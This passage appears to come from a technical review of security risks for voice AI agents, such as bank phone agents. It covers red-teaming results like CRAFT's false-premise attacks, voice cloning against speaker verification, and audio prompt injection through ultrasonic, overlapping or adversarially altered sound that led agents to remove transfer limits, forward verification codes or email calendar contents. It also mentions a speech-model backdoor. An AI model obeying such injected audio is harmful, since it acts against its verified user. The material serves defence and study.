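Limits on attempts reduce what an impostor can gain from a leak. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's guidance on digital identity, caps consecutive failures at 100 per account and lets agencies set a lower limit. In the example with 1,000 values per detail, an impostor with *n* attempts succeeds with probability

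$$\frac{n}{1{,}000^2} \ \text{ without the leak, and } \ \left(\frac{n}{1{,}000}\right)^2 \ \text{ with it.}$$

At 100 attempts the leak raises the chance from 0.01% to 1%. At three attempts both chances are below one in 100,000.

The limit has to apply to the account, not just the call, because a caller who is locked out can hang up and ring again. VAmoS Part Deux couldn't test this, since each call began with a fresh copy of the records. A strict limit also locks out honest callers. Bhosale and colleagues found that agents misheard about one spoken credential in six over a simulated phone line. If a check needs three credentials and the errors are independent, about 42% of honest attempts fail, and about 7% of honest callers fail three times in a row. The real figure is probably higher than 7%, because an agent that mishears an unusual surname once is likely to mishear it again. An account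 limit also lets anyone lock a customer out by failing the check on purpose.

### Steps that disappear under pressure

Riley's policy requires freezing a lost or stolen card before replacing it. The replacement can take 14 business days to arrive, and whoever has the old card may be able to spend with it until someone freezes or cancels it. When a caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, agents followed the policy in only one of 33 calls.

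This is the worst result in the table, but it may overstate the danger. Meyer and colleagues describe the rule in one place as freezing the card first and in another as offering to freeze it. If the rule is only to offer, an agent that offers and accepts a refusal has followed it. The caller may also be the real customer, who can reasonably expect to decide what happens to their own card. The result does show that a caller's objection can change the order in which an agent uses its tools. That order may protect the bank or, in other procedures, another customer.

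A company can enforce a step like this in code, just as it can enforce verification. The replacement tool would not run until the card is frozen. The company would first have to decide which steps a customer may waive. It can easily leave that undecided when it writes a policy for a language model.

Anger alone seems to affect agents less than a specific objection does. In VAmoS Part Deux, agents completed 30.4% of calls from angry customers and 27.8% of calls from calm ones, but the two groups had different tasks, so this doesn't show that anger makes completion more likely. Agents transferred 7.6% of the angry calls to a human, compared with 4.1% of the calm ones, even though no task called for a transfer. A transfer might help an attacker, because the human who takes the call may have broader permissions and can also be deceived.

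### Are agents better at refusing than at helping?

Across the eleven agents in VAmoS Bench, the pass rate was 73.4% on adversarial scenarios, 65.8% on simple requests and 52.2% on complex ones. Eight of the agents did best on adversarial scenarios. This suggests that not every confident caller can talk a voice agent past its rules, particularly as six of the eleven used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model.

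The comparison overstates how well the agents resist manipulation, though, because on most adversarial calls nothing should happen. A complex request may require the agent to find the right card, freeze it, order a replacement, read the result and report it accurately, and one mistake fails the call. Poor tool use therefore lowers an agent's score more on honest calls than on adversarial ones. OpenAI's smaller realtime model passed 70.8% of adversarial calls but only 44.4% of simple requests. Skill at ordinary requests doesn't guarantee resistance to manipulation. Retell's agent passed 74.4% of simple requests but only 58.3% of adversarial calls.

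The average also covers scenarios that almost every agent passed and one that almost every agent failed. Once attackers find a method that works, they will keep using it rather than spread their calls evenly across methods, and others will copy them. This happened with the Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions circulated on Telegram, including advice to use a connection that appeared to be near the victim's home town.

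The callers in VAmoS Bench could respond to what Riley said, but each scenario set their goal and general approach, and they carried nothing over between calls. Such a test can show that an agent falls for a known trick, but not how well it would resist someone who studies the policy and plans around it.

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, measured that difference with text agents. They took 20 airline requests that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, and had a language model pursue each one four times. Their system, CRAFT, prepares before it talks. One component finds the parts of the policy that bear on the request, another devises a false premise (that the customer bought insurance, for example), and a third lists true facts to avoid mentioning. A fourth conducts the conversation. With GPT-4o as both attacker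 and agent, the attack success rates were:

| Attacker | One attempt | Within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional appeals | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Direct prompt injection | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Insistent repetition | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain request, no strategy | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| A well-known general jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

CRAFT's success depended mostly on the false premise. Without the component that devised it, CRAFT succeeded in 46.6% of single attempts, barely more than the plain request did. The agent could have checked many of these claims against the customer's record, but it often took the customer's word. Insisting on the premise later in the conversation also helped, even after the agent had rejected it once.

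Identity checks held up better than rules about refunds. In 30 shop requests where the policy required authentication first, CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip it in 2.5% of attempts and Qwen2.5 in 31.7%. Nakash and colleagues also tried defending the airline agents with better prompts. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply helped most, but CRAFT still succeeded within four attempts more than 80% of the time, averaged over five models.

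These exact rates are a poor guide to how a current phone agent would perform, because the models date from 2024, the conversations were in text, and the attacker had the full policy document. But the attacker didn't learn from its failures, so a patient human might do better, as human attackers did at the identity checks in Li and colleagues' Aegis tests.

Newer models can still be persuaded. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations. Compliance with a request for help making a regulated drug rose from 35.3% to 51.3% when the request used a principle of persuasion. A bank's agent faces different requests and has a written policy to follow, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size.

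### Impostors who know the right answers

An agent can follow Riley's policy perfectly and still serve an impostor. Someone who has stolen a wallet can read the name and last four digits from the card, and may find the address on a driving licence.

According to NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, the agency withdrew security questions for authenticating people because the answers are often "private but not secret". Customers give the same answers to several companies, so a breach at one exposes the answers they use at the others. A customer may also say "Central High" one year and "Central High School" the next, and speech recognition adds more variation, so a voice agent has even more reason than a website to accept inexact matches.

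Caller ID isn't a good substitute, because callers can fake the number they appear to be calling from, much as the Instagram attackers disguised their location. An unfamiliar number may be a useful warning, but the agent shouldn't give a caller access to anything just because the number is familiar.

### Cloned voices

Some companies use the caller's voice as the credential. Speaker verification software converts a recording of the caller into a list of numbers, called a voiceprint, and compares it with one made from an earlier recording of the customer. If the two are similar enough, the caller passes. The company chooses the similarity threshold, usually so that very few strangers get through.

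A voice verifier strict enough to reject almost all strangers can still accept cloned voices. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a verifier to accept one stranger in 10,000. They tested it with clones of 50 Mandarin speakers' voices, made with three open-source systems. The verifier accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three systems.

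The verifier was a standard research model that Hong and colleagues trained themselves, so a bank's system may do better or worse, although they present the result as a weakness of commercial products. They also gave the cloning systems 20 minutes of each person's speech, which is much easier to find for a podcaster than for most bank customers.

Companies can add a second model that tries to detect synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues' best detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on clones from the same systems that had produced its training data. This means that, with the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, it accepted 0.83% of clones and rejected 0.83% of genuine speakers. On speech from eight newer systems, the equal error rate was 24.84%. The newer set had only 326 recordings, but the increase is too large to be due to chance.

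A much larger competition found a similar weakness. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *AT-ADD*, tested fake-speech detectors on about 146,000 recordings. These included synthesis methods absent from the training data, as well as realistic noise, compression and replay through loudspeakers. The winner scored 90.71% on Macro-F1, a measure that gives genuine and fake speech equal weight, while the best baseline scored 76.73%. The top five entries' errors clustered on particular synthesis methods and on replayed speech, so an attacker who happened to choose one of those methods would evade detection much more often than average. Entrants could train only on the organisers' data, a restriction commercial developers don't face.

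Vendors report better results. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector, cites an October 2026 post by the leaderboard operator Podonos, with a headline claiming that 13 systems clear 95%. Even at that level, false alarms would be a problem on a phone line. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a clone, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both clones and genuine voices. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 clones but also flag 4,995 genuine customers. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, so an alarm could justify another check by the bank but hardly hanging up.

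Passing suspicious calls to a human is not a reliable defense against cloned voices, because listeners often can't tell a clone from the real speaker. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 people and asked whether the speaker was the same. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker 59% of the time, and recognized two genuine recordings of one person as the same speaker only 69% of the time. An employee who judged by ear would therefore admit most clones and turn away many real customers. People are no better at telling whether a voice is synthetic. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which listeners were right about 60% of the time.

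Criminals already use AI voice clones to deceive people. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* reports the theft of €95 million from an Italian bank.

NIST's guidelines prohibit voice comparison for authentication. They permit one-time codes sent over the phone network, but class them as a restricted method and advise checking first for a recent SIM change or a transfer of the number to another carrier. A code sent to the number on file is much stronger than caller ID, because an impostor has to receive it. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped the Instagram takeovers. But a code can't stop an impostor who calls the customer at the same time, pretends to be the bank and asks for the code.

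NIST counts only cryptographic methods, such as passkeys, as resistant to that kind of relay. A bank could apply this to phone calls by having the customer approve a transfer in its app, with the payee and the amount on the screen. The agent would have no authority to waive this check, however persuasive or familiar the caller sounded. Someone who had lost both their phone and their wallet couldn't use the app, so the bank would still need a weaker check for urgent requests. It could accept that check only for freezing cards, since an impostor who passed it would cause inconvenience but get no money or data.

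## Instructions hidden in sound

*Audio injection* is prompt injection that arrives as sound. The attacker may talk over the user or alter a recording that the agent will later take in. For example, a bank customer might call from a café, pass the identity check and ask for a balance while someone at the next table speaks an instruction that the customer doesn't notice. The customer's microphone picks up both voices, and the agent already has permission to use the account, so it can act on the stranger's instruction even though the bank identified the caller correctly.

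Talking over the user and altering a recording both worked on most of the models that researchers tested in 2026. An attacker can talk over the user without any inside knowledge of the model. An altered recording can be much harder to notice, but making one requires the weights (the numbers learned in training) of the target model or a closely related one.

### Why an agent obeys sound its user did not choose

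People choose the words they type and the files they attach. A microphone picks up whatever is audible and delivers the total:

$$y(t) = x_{\text{user}}(t) + x_{\text{other}}(t)$$

Nothing in $y(t)$ marks which part came from the user. A wake word or a talk button shortens the time in which a stranger's voice can enter the signal, but it doesn't separate that voice from the user's while the user is speaking.

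The user may not notice an instruction hidden in sound. Listeners follow one voice and ignore the others, and they can't make out speech that is too fast, too distorted or in a language they don't know. Developers train speech models to handle these conditions because real customers have accents, bad phone lines and background noise. A model can therefore understand an instruction that the user heard only as noise. Models are also poor at ignoring sounds that aren't meant for them, as the selectivity scores in τ-Voice showed.

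Understanding a voice is a separate matter from deciding whether its owner may give orders. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of attacks on agents that process audio, write the difference down. For a requested operation $u$ in a context $c$, the system estimates who spoke, $\hat{s}$, and whom they were addressing, $\hat{d}$. A policy $P$ then allows the operation (1) or refuses it (0). Security fails when

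$$P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad P(s^*, d^*, u, c) = 0,$$

where $s^*$ and $d^*$ are the true speaker and addressee. In the café, the agent takes the stranger's words for the customer's, and the policy approves the request. Better speech recognition doesn't correct that mistake, and may make it more common. Wang and colleagues also found that the checks agents run before they execute a tool call rarely consider who spoke.

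### Ultrasonic attacks on older assistants

Security researchers exploited differences between what microphones pick up and what people hear well before voice agents used language models. A microphone slightly distorts very high frequencies, which can turn part of an ultrasonic signal into a signal at speech frequencies. DolphinAttack, published in 2017, used this distortion to give voice assistants commands that people nearby could not hear.

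Early attacks that hid commands in sound needed special ultrasonic hardware. The NUIT attack, published in 2023, needed only ordinary loudspeakers and signals near the upper limit of hearing. The University of Texas at San Antonio describes how an online video could carry such a signal to the microphone of the device playing it, or to another device in the room.

These attacks delivered short commands, but *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to deliver long prompts asking language models for harmful content. Across different noises, distances, angles and recording devices, Grok-4 failed to refuse 68% to 78% of the requests. When 32 listeners tried to distinguish background noise containing a hidden prompt from the same noise without one, they were right 48% to 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The researchers tested for harmful answers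 rather than tool calls, but the same method could deliver prompts that ask for tool calls.

A telephone line doesn't necessarily stop an ultrasonic attack, even though it transmits only a narrow range of frequencies. The caller's microphone converts the ultrasound to speech, which the line then carries.

### Talking over the user: AudioAgentSecurity

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the café case. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, released in July 2026, uses 200 pairs of requests from eight settings, such as smart homes, finance and navigation. In each pair, one synthetic voice makes the user's request and another gives the attacker's instruction, and software mixes the two so that they overlap. The agents have more than 50 mock tools in a sandbox. In one trial, the user asked to pay a water bill, and the agent removed the limit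 on transfers. In another, the user asked for a calendar entry, and the agent set up forwarding of text messages that contained verification codes.

The benchmark disguises the attacker's speech in ten ways. Two put it at frequencies that people can't hear or can barely hear. Five distort it until it resembles noise or faint whispering. The other three leave it audible but speed it up, translate it or put it in a dialect. An opening phrase presents the instruction as the agent's legitimate next step. When only this phrase changed, average attack success ranged from 20% to 61%.

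Eleven models with direct audio input were tested against each disguise 200 times. Qwen-Max, a language model, helped judge whether each agent had followed the attacker's instructions by comparing the agent's tool calls with those it made without an attack. The average attack success rate was 49.4%, and the average benign completion rate fell from 76.0% without an attack to 25.2% with one. The last column below shows the attack success rate divided by the benign completion rate without an attack.

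| Model | Attack success | Benign completion, no attack | Benign completion, under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1% | 93.0% | 41.0% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 82.0% | 36.8% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 49.6% | 83.0% | 29.3% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 45.1% | 93.5% | 34.6% | 0.48 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 32.9% | 61.5% | 16.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.0% | 42.0% | 10.1% | 0.64 |

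Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was hijacked least often, but it was also the worst at ordinary requests, completing only 42% of them even with no attack. Like Nova 2 Sonic in the functional tests, it looks secure partly because it performs poorly. A model that fails to follow most of its user's clear instructions will also fail to follow many of the attacker's. The next upgrade might make it easier to hijack by making it better at following instructions.

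The ratio is a crude correction for this. It moves Flash-Lite from first to fifth of the eleven models and puts Qwen3-Omni-Flash first. The correction assumes that the attacker's instructions are about as hard to carry out as the user's, which may not be true. A tester could check this by playing each hostile instruction on its own, as an ordinary user request, and counting how often the model completes it.

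Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger perception makes models easier to hijack, and across the eleven models the correlation between ordinary competence and attack success is 0.79. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the most capable model when not under attack, had a below-average attack success rate. Competence may make a model more vulnerable, but some models are evidently much better than others of similar ability at following the user's instructions despite the attack. All eleven are now at least a generation old, so their ranking matters less than the overall pattern.

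The average over ten disguises also understates every model's vulnerability, since an attacker can pick the most effective disguise. Attack success ranged from 5.8% for whispering to 81.6% for the ultrasonic disguise, and even Flash-Lite followed the ultrasonic instructions 64.5% of the time.

Whispered instructions rarely took control of the agent, but they cut the completion rate for benign tasks from 76.0% to 22.6%. An attacker who only wanted to make a voice agent useless therefore wouldn't need to hijack it.

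An attack is more worrying when the agent also completes the user's request, because a customer who gets the balance they asked for has little reason to suspect that anything else happened. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the high-frequency disguise reached the attacker's goal in 86.5% of trials, and the model completed the user's request in 51.0%. Those figures add up to 137.5%, so the agent did both in at least 37.5% of trials.

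### In a room, with people listening

Mixing an attack into an audio file is easier than carrying one out in a public place, so Liu and colleagues also played the attacks through loudspeakers to a real device. Average success was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it pointed at a right angle to it. Distance weakened most attacks, particularly the inaudible ones. Foreign-language speech worked best at a distance, succeeding in ten of twelve individual cases at two to five metres. Twelve cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an attacker doesn't have to be right next to the device.

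Precise timing mattered little. Attacks succeeded about as often, or more often, when they covered more of the user's speech. But the agent then completed the user's own request less often, and when the attack covered more than three-quarters of that request, the completion rate often fell below 20%.

Twenty volunteers from the laboratory then asked a commercial phone with a built-in agent, the Doubao AI Smartphone, to check the weather and plan a route. They didn't know when or how the phone would be attacked. Inaudible attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. Distorted speech was also effective, but volunteers often noticed something odd. With dialects and similar disguises, they noticed a voice but didn't understand its purpose. In a separate demonstration, the phone's agent shared the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker.

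The drop from 82% to about 60% for inaudible attacks is unsurprising, even though the models and test conditions differed. An ultrasonic signal becomes speech only inside a microphone. The benchmark's audio files presumably contained the already converted signal, so the models received fairly clear speech. The physical attack needed specialised equipment, and its signal had to remain usable after travelling through a room.

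These tests leave a gap for telephone agents, many of which are cascaded. A speech recogniser given two overlapping voices might transcribe both, drop the quieter one or produce nonsense. AudioAgentSecurity doesn't report how often each would happen. Any of the stranger's words that reach the language model will at least appear in the transcript.

### Altered recordings: AudioHijack

An attacker with access to a model's weights can control its responses without hidden speech. Chen, Wang and colleagues used a system called AudioHijack to alter ordinary speech, music and sound effects so that models responded as the attacker wished. They presented the work, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

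A model converts a recording into numbers and predicts its reply from them. Someone with the model's weights can calculate which small changes to the recording make a chosen reply more likely, and can keep adjusting the recording until the model produces that reply. The reply may be a tool call, or a sentence in which the model agrees to make one. The model then continues as if the user had asked for the tool call. To people, the changes sound like a little extra echo.

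The attacker in this case makes the audio but doesn't know what the user will ask. The user may want a summary of an online video, or may have an assistant taking notes in a meeting where the attacker speaks. Chen and colleagues therefore prepared each recording using 100 different user requests and tested it with 100 new ones.

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 models, trying to make them misbehave in six ways: claiming they couldn't hear anything, refusing reasonable requests, stating falsehoods, passing on phishing links, adopting a strange persona and misusing their tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, except on SpeechGPT, where they ranged from 15% to 42%. SpeechGPT represents all sound with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, while comparable models use more than 16,300, and Chen and colleagues think this leaves the attacker too little room for fine adjustments. SpeechGPT seems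 to be another model that is harder to attack because it perceives less detail.

Three of the models could use tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. When the attacker wanted a single tool call, such as downloading a file, the models made it correctly in 78% to 100% of trials. When the attacker wanted them to read the calendar and email its contents, Ultravox-v5 did so in 95% of trials and Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%. Voxtral-Mini did so in only 59%, because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

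Chen and colleagues then sent recordings prepared on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini to three commercial models from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI:

| Commercial model | Model used to prepare the recording | Tool misuse | Phishing links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Open version of the same model | 58% | 67% |
| Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Open version of the same model | 65% | 52% |
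| Voxtral Small (Mistral) | Voxtral-Mini | 41% | 14% |

The researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copies, so an untested recording would do worse. Voxtral Small has a much larger language model than Voxtral-Mini but shares its audio encoder, the part that converts sound into numbers. Despite this shared encoder, the attack was much less effective when transferred between the two models, especially where it had to reproduce an exact web address.

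That dependence is the main limit on AudioHijack. The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one, and Chen and colleagues say that transfer between model families remains weak. Their results are therefore not evidence that the attack would work on a closed model such as GPT or Gemini, though they don't rule it out. A company whose phone agent runs on an open-weight model is more exposed, because the attacker can download the same weights. In Futurism's *The Quiet Place*, lead author Meng Chen says that an attacker can prepare a signal in half an hour and then reuse it whatever the user says. CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds* reports that the researchers informed both companies before publication and that Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

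The word "imperceptible" in the paper's title also needs qualification. Chen and colleagues ran no listening test. They used computed measures of sound quality that compared each altered recording with an echoing copy of the original rather than with the original. Speech recordings scored 3.16 on a scale of perceived quality that ends at about 4.5. A listener who has never heard the original probably wouldn't object to some echo, but nobody has measured how many would notice. The researchers also supplied the recordings as files, so it is unclear how well the attack would survive a loudspeaker, a room and a telephone line. Wang and colleagues report that other attacks have survived audio compression, so a company shouldn't count on its phone codec to remove them.

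Hidden instructions work less often in longer recordings. On Gemma-3n, a small model, altering one 15-second stretch worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering a longer stretch raised that rate to 89%.

An altered recording is harder to investigate than a hidden voice. It contains no extra words, so a transcript from an unrelated speech recogniser would probably show only the original speech. The first sign of trouble would be the model's reply or its tool call. An investigator would need the recording itself, which a company that stores only transcripts doesn't have. A third possibility is that nobody tampered with the recording and the speech model has a backdoor, as in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), where one chosen person's voice activated it.

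### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is to warn the model about injected instructions in a sentence or two of the prompt. This helped little in either study. Liu and colleagues tried two such prompts, only on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and both reduced attack success less than their own defence did. Chen and colleagues added worked examples of an attack to the prompt, and attack success fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. A warning cannot separate the voices because the model takes in the mixture as a whole.

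Liu and colleagues' own defence, CADV, works on the audio before the agent receives it:

1. It splits the sound into a main voice and a secondary track. If the secondary track is nearly silent, the request goes through.
2. It compares voiceprints of the two tracks to judge whether they come from the same person.
3. It transcribes the secondary track to see whether it contains meaningful words.

CADV blocks a request only if the audio contains a second track with speech in a different voice. Users don't have to enrol their voices first, which suits a phone line that strangers call. Averaged over the ten disguises, the attack success rate fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. It fell from 70.6% to 2.3% for the high-frequency disguise, but only from 81.6% to 34.0% for the ultrasonic one.

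How often CADV wrongly flags harmless requests depends on where the user is. Liu and colleagues mixed 200 harmless requests with recorded background noise from each of six places. CADV flagged none of them in a station and at most three in street traffic, on a bus or in a park. It flagged 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a small meeting room with several people talking. Much of this is because the third step checks whether the secondary track contains words, not whether those words are an instruction to the agent, so CADV can mistake background conversation for an attack.

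A stricter third step might help, but an attacker could then phrase an instruction to resemble conversation. CADV also assumes that the attacker sounds different from the user. Its developers acknowledge that a replay of the user's voice or a good clone could defeat it, and they didn't test either. Hong and colleagues' tests of cloned voices suggest that the weakness is real.

Separating voices wouldn't help against AudioHijack, which adds no second voice. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of detecting it instead:

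| Defence against AudioHijack | Result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether its reply matches the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks | Wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings; adds a second model call |
| Hide part of the audio and see how much the model's predictions change | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% | Too many false alarms for everyday use |
| Distort the audio and see how much the predictions change | Little better than guessing | Ordinary distortion failed to remove the attack |
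| Measure how much the model attends to the recording and how much to the user | Caught 93% of attacks | Needs access to the model's internals |

Self-review failed most often when the hijacked model merely refused a request or said it couldn't hear, which models also do for legitimate reasons. Self-review did better with plainly malicious replies.

The attention measure works because AudioHijack has to draw the model's attention towards the altered recording and away from the user. A simple classifier based on this shift had a precision of 98%, meaning that 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered. If half the recordings in the test were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. But a company that rents its model through an API can't see the attention weights, so only the model's provider could run this check.

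### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues also tested the attention measure against an attacker who knew about it and prepared recordings that drew less attention. The share of attacks that the classifier caught fell from 93% to 69%, so attacks were more than four times as likely to escape detection. The classifier's precision fell from 98% to 90%, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. A defence deserves little credit for a high score if it has been tested only against attacks prepared without knowledge of it, as is the case for CADV and the other detectors discussed here.

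A more basic problem with detectors for ultrasonic sound is that the recording device may remove the evidence they need. Some detectors compare the signal at several microphones, and others look for traces that the high frequencies leave behind. Ling and colleagues recorded their signals on three devices and found that two of them, including an iPhone 14 Pro, filtered out the high frequencies before any software could inspect them. This left the converted speech but removed the evidence of where it came from. A phone manufacturer could put a detector closer to the microphone, but a bank at the other end of the line can't.

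Other defenses include purification software, which rebuilds a recording to try to remove the attacker's changes. According to Wang and colleagues, it may also remove tone of voice and other cues that the agent needs. Developers can also train a model to ignore bystanders, or add a classifier that decides whether speech is meant for the device. Neither of these identifies the speaker or checks what that person is allowed to do, so a bystander who addresses the agent directly might still be able to give it instructions.

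A defence published in September 2026 has much better figures but addresses a different problem. In *AEGIS* (2026), which is unrelated to the call-centre tests of the same name, Liao, Chiu and colleagues found that models often register internally that a spoken request is harmful but answer it anyway. Their defence detects that internal signal and steers the model towards refusal. Across six models, it cut unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4% on average, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. However, the researchers built it for users who ask for something dangerous. A detector of harmful content has little to detect when a bystander says "Email my calendar to this address", because the same sentence is harmless when the calendar's owner says it.

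A result from text agents suggests a possible reason why audio injection is hard to stop. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used a synthetic voice to read untrusted text containing injected instructions to the model, while the trusted instructions stayed in writing. Attack success fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 Omni plus. The method added delay and expense, and GPT-Audio mini's task completion under attack dropped from 100% to 91.3%. These models seem to resist untrusted speech fairly well when their trusted instructions arrive through a different channel, although reading a text aloud may also spoil tricks that depend on its layout. A voice agent can't separate trusted from untrusted input this way, because its user and any bystander both reach it as sound.

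The operator can decide what happens after an alarm. If CADV blocks the call, a 35% false alarm rate in meetings makes the agent unusable there. If the alarm only suspends transfers and outgoing email until the customer approves them, most people who ask for a balance will never notice the alarm. Liu and colleagues propose that the agent ask the user aloud whether they made the request, but a bystander could also answer "yes". Asking for approval on the customer's own screen would avoid that problem.

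## Errors and tampering in speech recognition

In a cascaded system, the language model treats the transcript as the caller's own request. If the speech recogniser writes "send five thousand" when a customer said "send five hundred", the transcript gives the model no grounds to reject the request, because it looks like an ordinary payment from a verified customer. A recogniser can make this mistake by accident, or because someone tampered with it during training.

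Some older dialogue systems kept track of uncertainty in speech recognition. Xu and colleagues describe designs that passed several candidate transcripts to the next stage. Giving a language model only one transcript leaves out what else the caller might have said.

### From a lost word to a wrong price

Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested agents that negotiate freight prices with trucking companies. Two were cascaded systems built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, and the third used OpenAI's GPT-Live. One scripted call shows how a one-digit error spreads:

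1. The trucker says, in Spanish, "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred".
2. The recogniser drops "five hundred", as it did in 20 of the 26 cascaded calls.
3. The language model reads "eighteen thousand" and continues the negotiation from 18,000 pesos.
4. Before the agent offers a price, it passes the amount to a tool that enforces a ceiling of 21,000 pesos. Both 18,000 and 18,500 are below the ceiling, so that limit can't catch the mistake.

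In responses that showed which amount the agent had understood, the cascaded agents used 18,000 in 11 of 12, and GPT-Live used 18,500 in all seven. Both cascaded agents used the same speech recogniser, so this is evidence about one product, not cascaded systems in general.

Overall accuracy figures understate how often speech recognition gets amounts wrong. The cascaded agents got 5% to 6% of all words wrong, but about 13% of amounts. GPT-Live got 1.5% of words and 2.9% of amounts wrong. Real calls would probably produce more errors, because one person recorded all the trucker's lines with a headset and the audio never crossed a telephone network.

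### Which words matter most

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much damage a single wrong word does. They made one-word changes to 210 written requests and gave each version to a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to produce the right tool call.

| Type of word changed | Fall in correct tool calls, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 |
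| Number | 21.9 |
| Name | 17.1 |
| Word that indicates the action | 12.4 |
| Other value the tool needs | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Any other word | 1.4 |

A second model showed nearly the same pattern. The drop for numbers is surprisingly small, since changing a number that the tool needs should make almost every call wrong. Perhaps many of the changes were sound-alikes, such as "to" for "two", which a model can correct from context. It couldn't correct a "7" misheard as a "1", so the table may understate the danger of misheard digits.

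Of the calls that these changes made incorrect, 48% had the right tool and fields but a wrong value. *From Text to Voice* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that take speech as input. These errors are more dangerous than malformed calls, which the backend rejects, because a well-formed payment to the wrong account goes through.

### Names, addresses and unfamiliar voices

Voice agents are particularly bad at collecting exact details. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), cooperative simulated callers supplied names, codes and addresses, and spelled them accurately when asked. A text agent completed all 200 tasks. The voice agents repeated each task in ordinary, noisy and interrupted calls, and got the detail right under all three conditions on only 14% to 41% of tasks. By type of detail, the rate was 60% for dates, 30% for personal names and 8% for email addresses.

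An attacker could profit from these errors without calling anyone. If an agent often mishears a popular email domain as a similar-sounding one, someone who registers the similar-sounding domain may receive other people's bank statements. Similarly, an account whose name sounds like a well-known company's might receive misdirected payments.

Each agent also understood some synthetic voices much better than others, with gaps of 15 to 28 percentage points between its best and worst. The agents made more effort to verify unusual names, but none did so for the voice it understood worst. Loosening identity checks for poorly understood callers would make them easier to impersonate. The five voices differed in more than accent, so the gaps don't measure the effect of accents alone. Ray and Barres tested only English and Popoca Moran and colleagues only Spanish, so neither experiment covers callers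 who switch languages mid-sentence.

An ordinary transcript also omits who said each word. If a customer's partner says "just close the account" in the background, the sentence may look like the customer's instruction. A bystander can also exploit this omission by deliberately speaking to the agent.

### When the log and the model disagree

A speech-to-speech model acts on the audio itself, so the transcript in the log usually comes from a separate recogniser. OpenAI tells developers to treat this transcript as "a rough guide" because it may differ from the model's interpretation. In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer describes saying "My wifi doesn't work" and finding "My wife isn't well" in the log, although the model had responded correctly.

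OpenAI's *realtime out of band transcription* shows developers how to have the voice model itself transcribe each turn, outside the conversation. The transcript probably matches what the model understood more closely, but it comes from a second pass over the audio and is not a record of the first.

A separate transcript can help reveal tampering with the voice model, because an independent recogniser may still record what the customer said, and investigators can compare that with the tool call. In a cascaded system, the log normally contains the same false transcript that the language model read, so it matches the tool call. The hybrid that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested is partly exposed to the same problem, because GPT-Live hands tool requests to a text model that reads a transcript.

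### Withdrawn requests

A correction can arrive after the agent has acted. Lin and colleagues found that some agents call tools before the caller finishes speaking, and callers also change their minds while a tool is running. *EchoChain* (2026) tested whether voice models revised their answers after an interruption, and no model passed more than half of 200 conversations.

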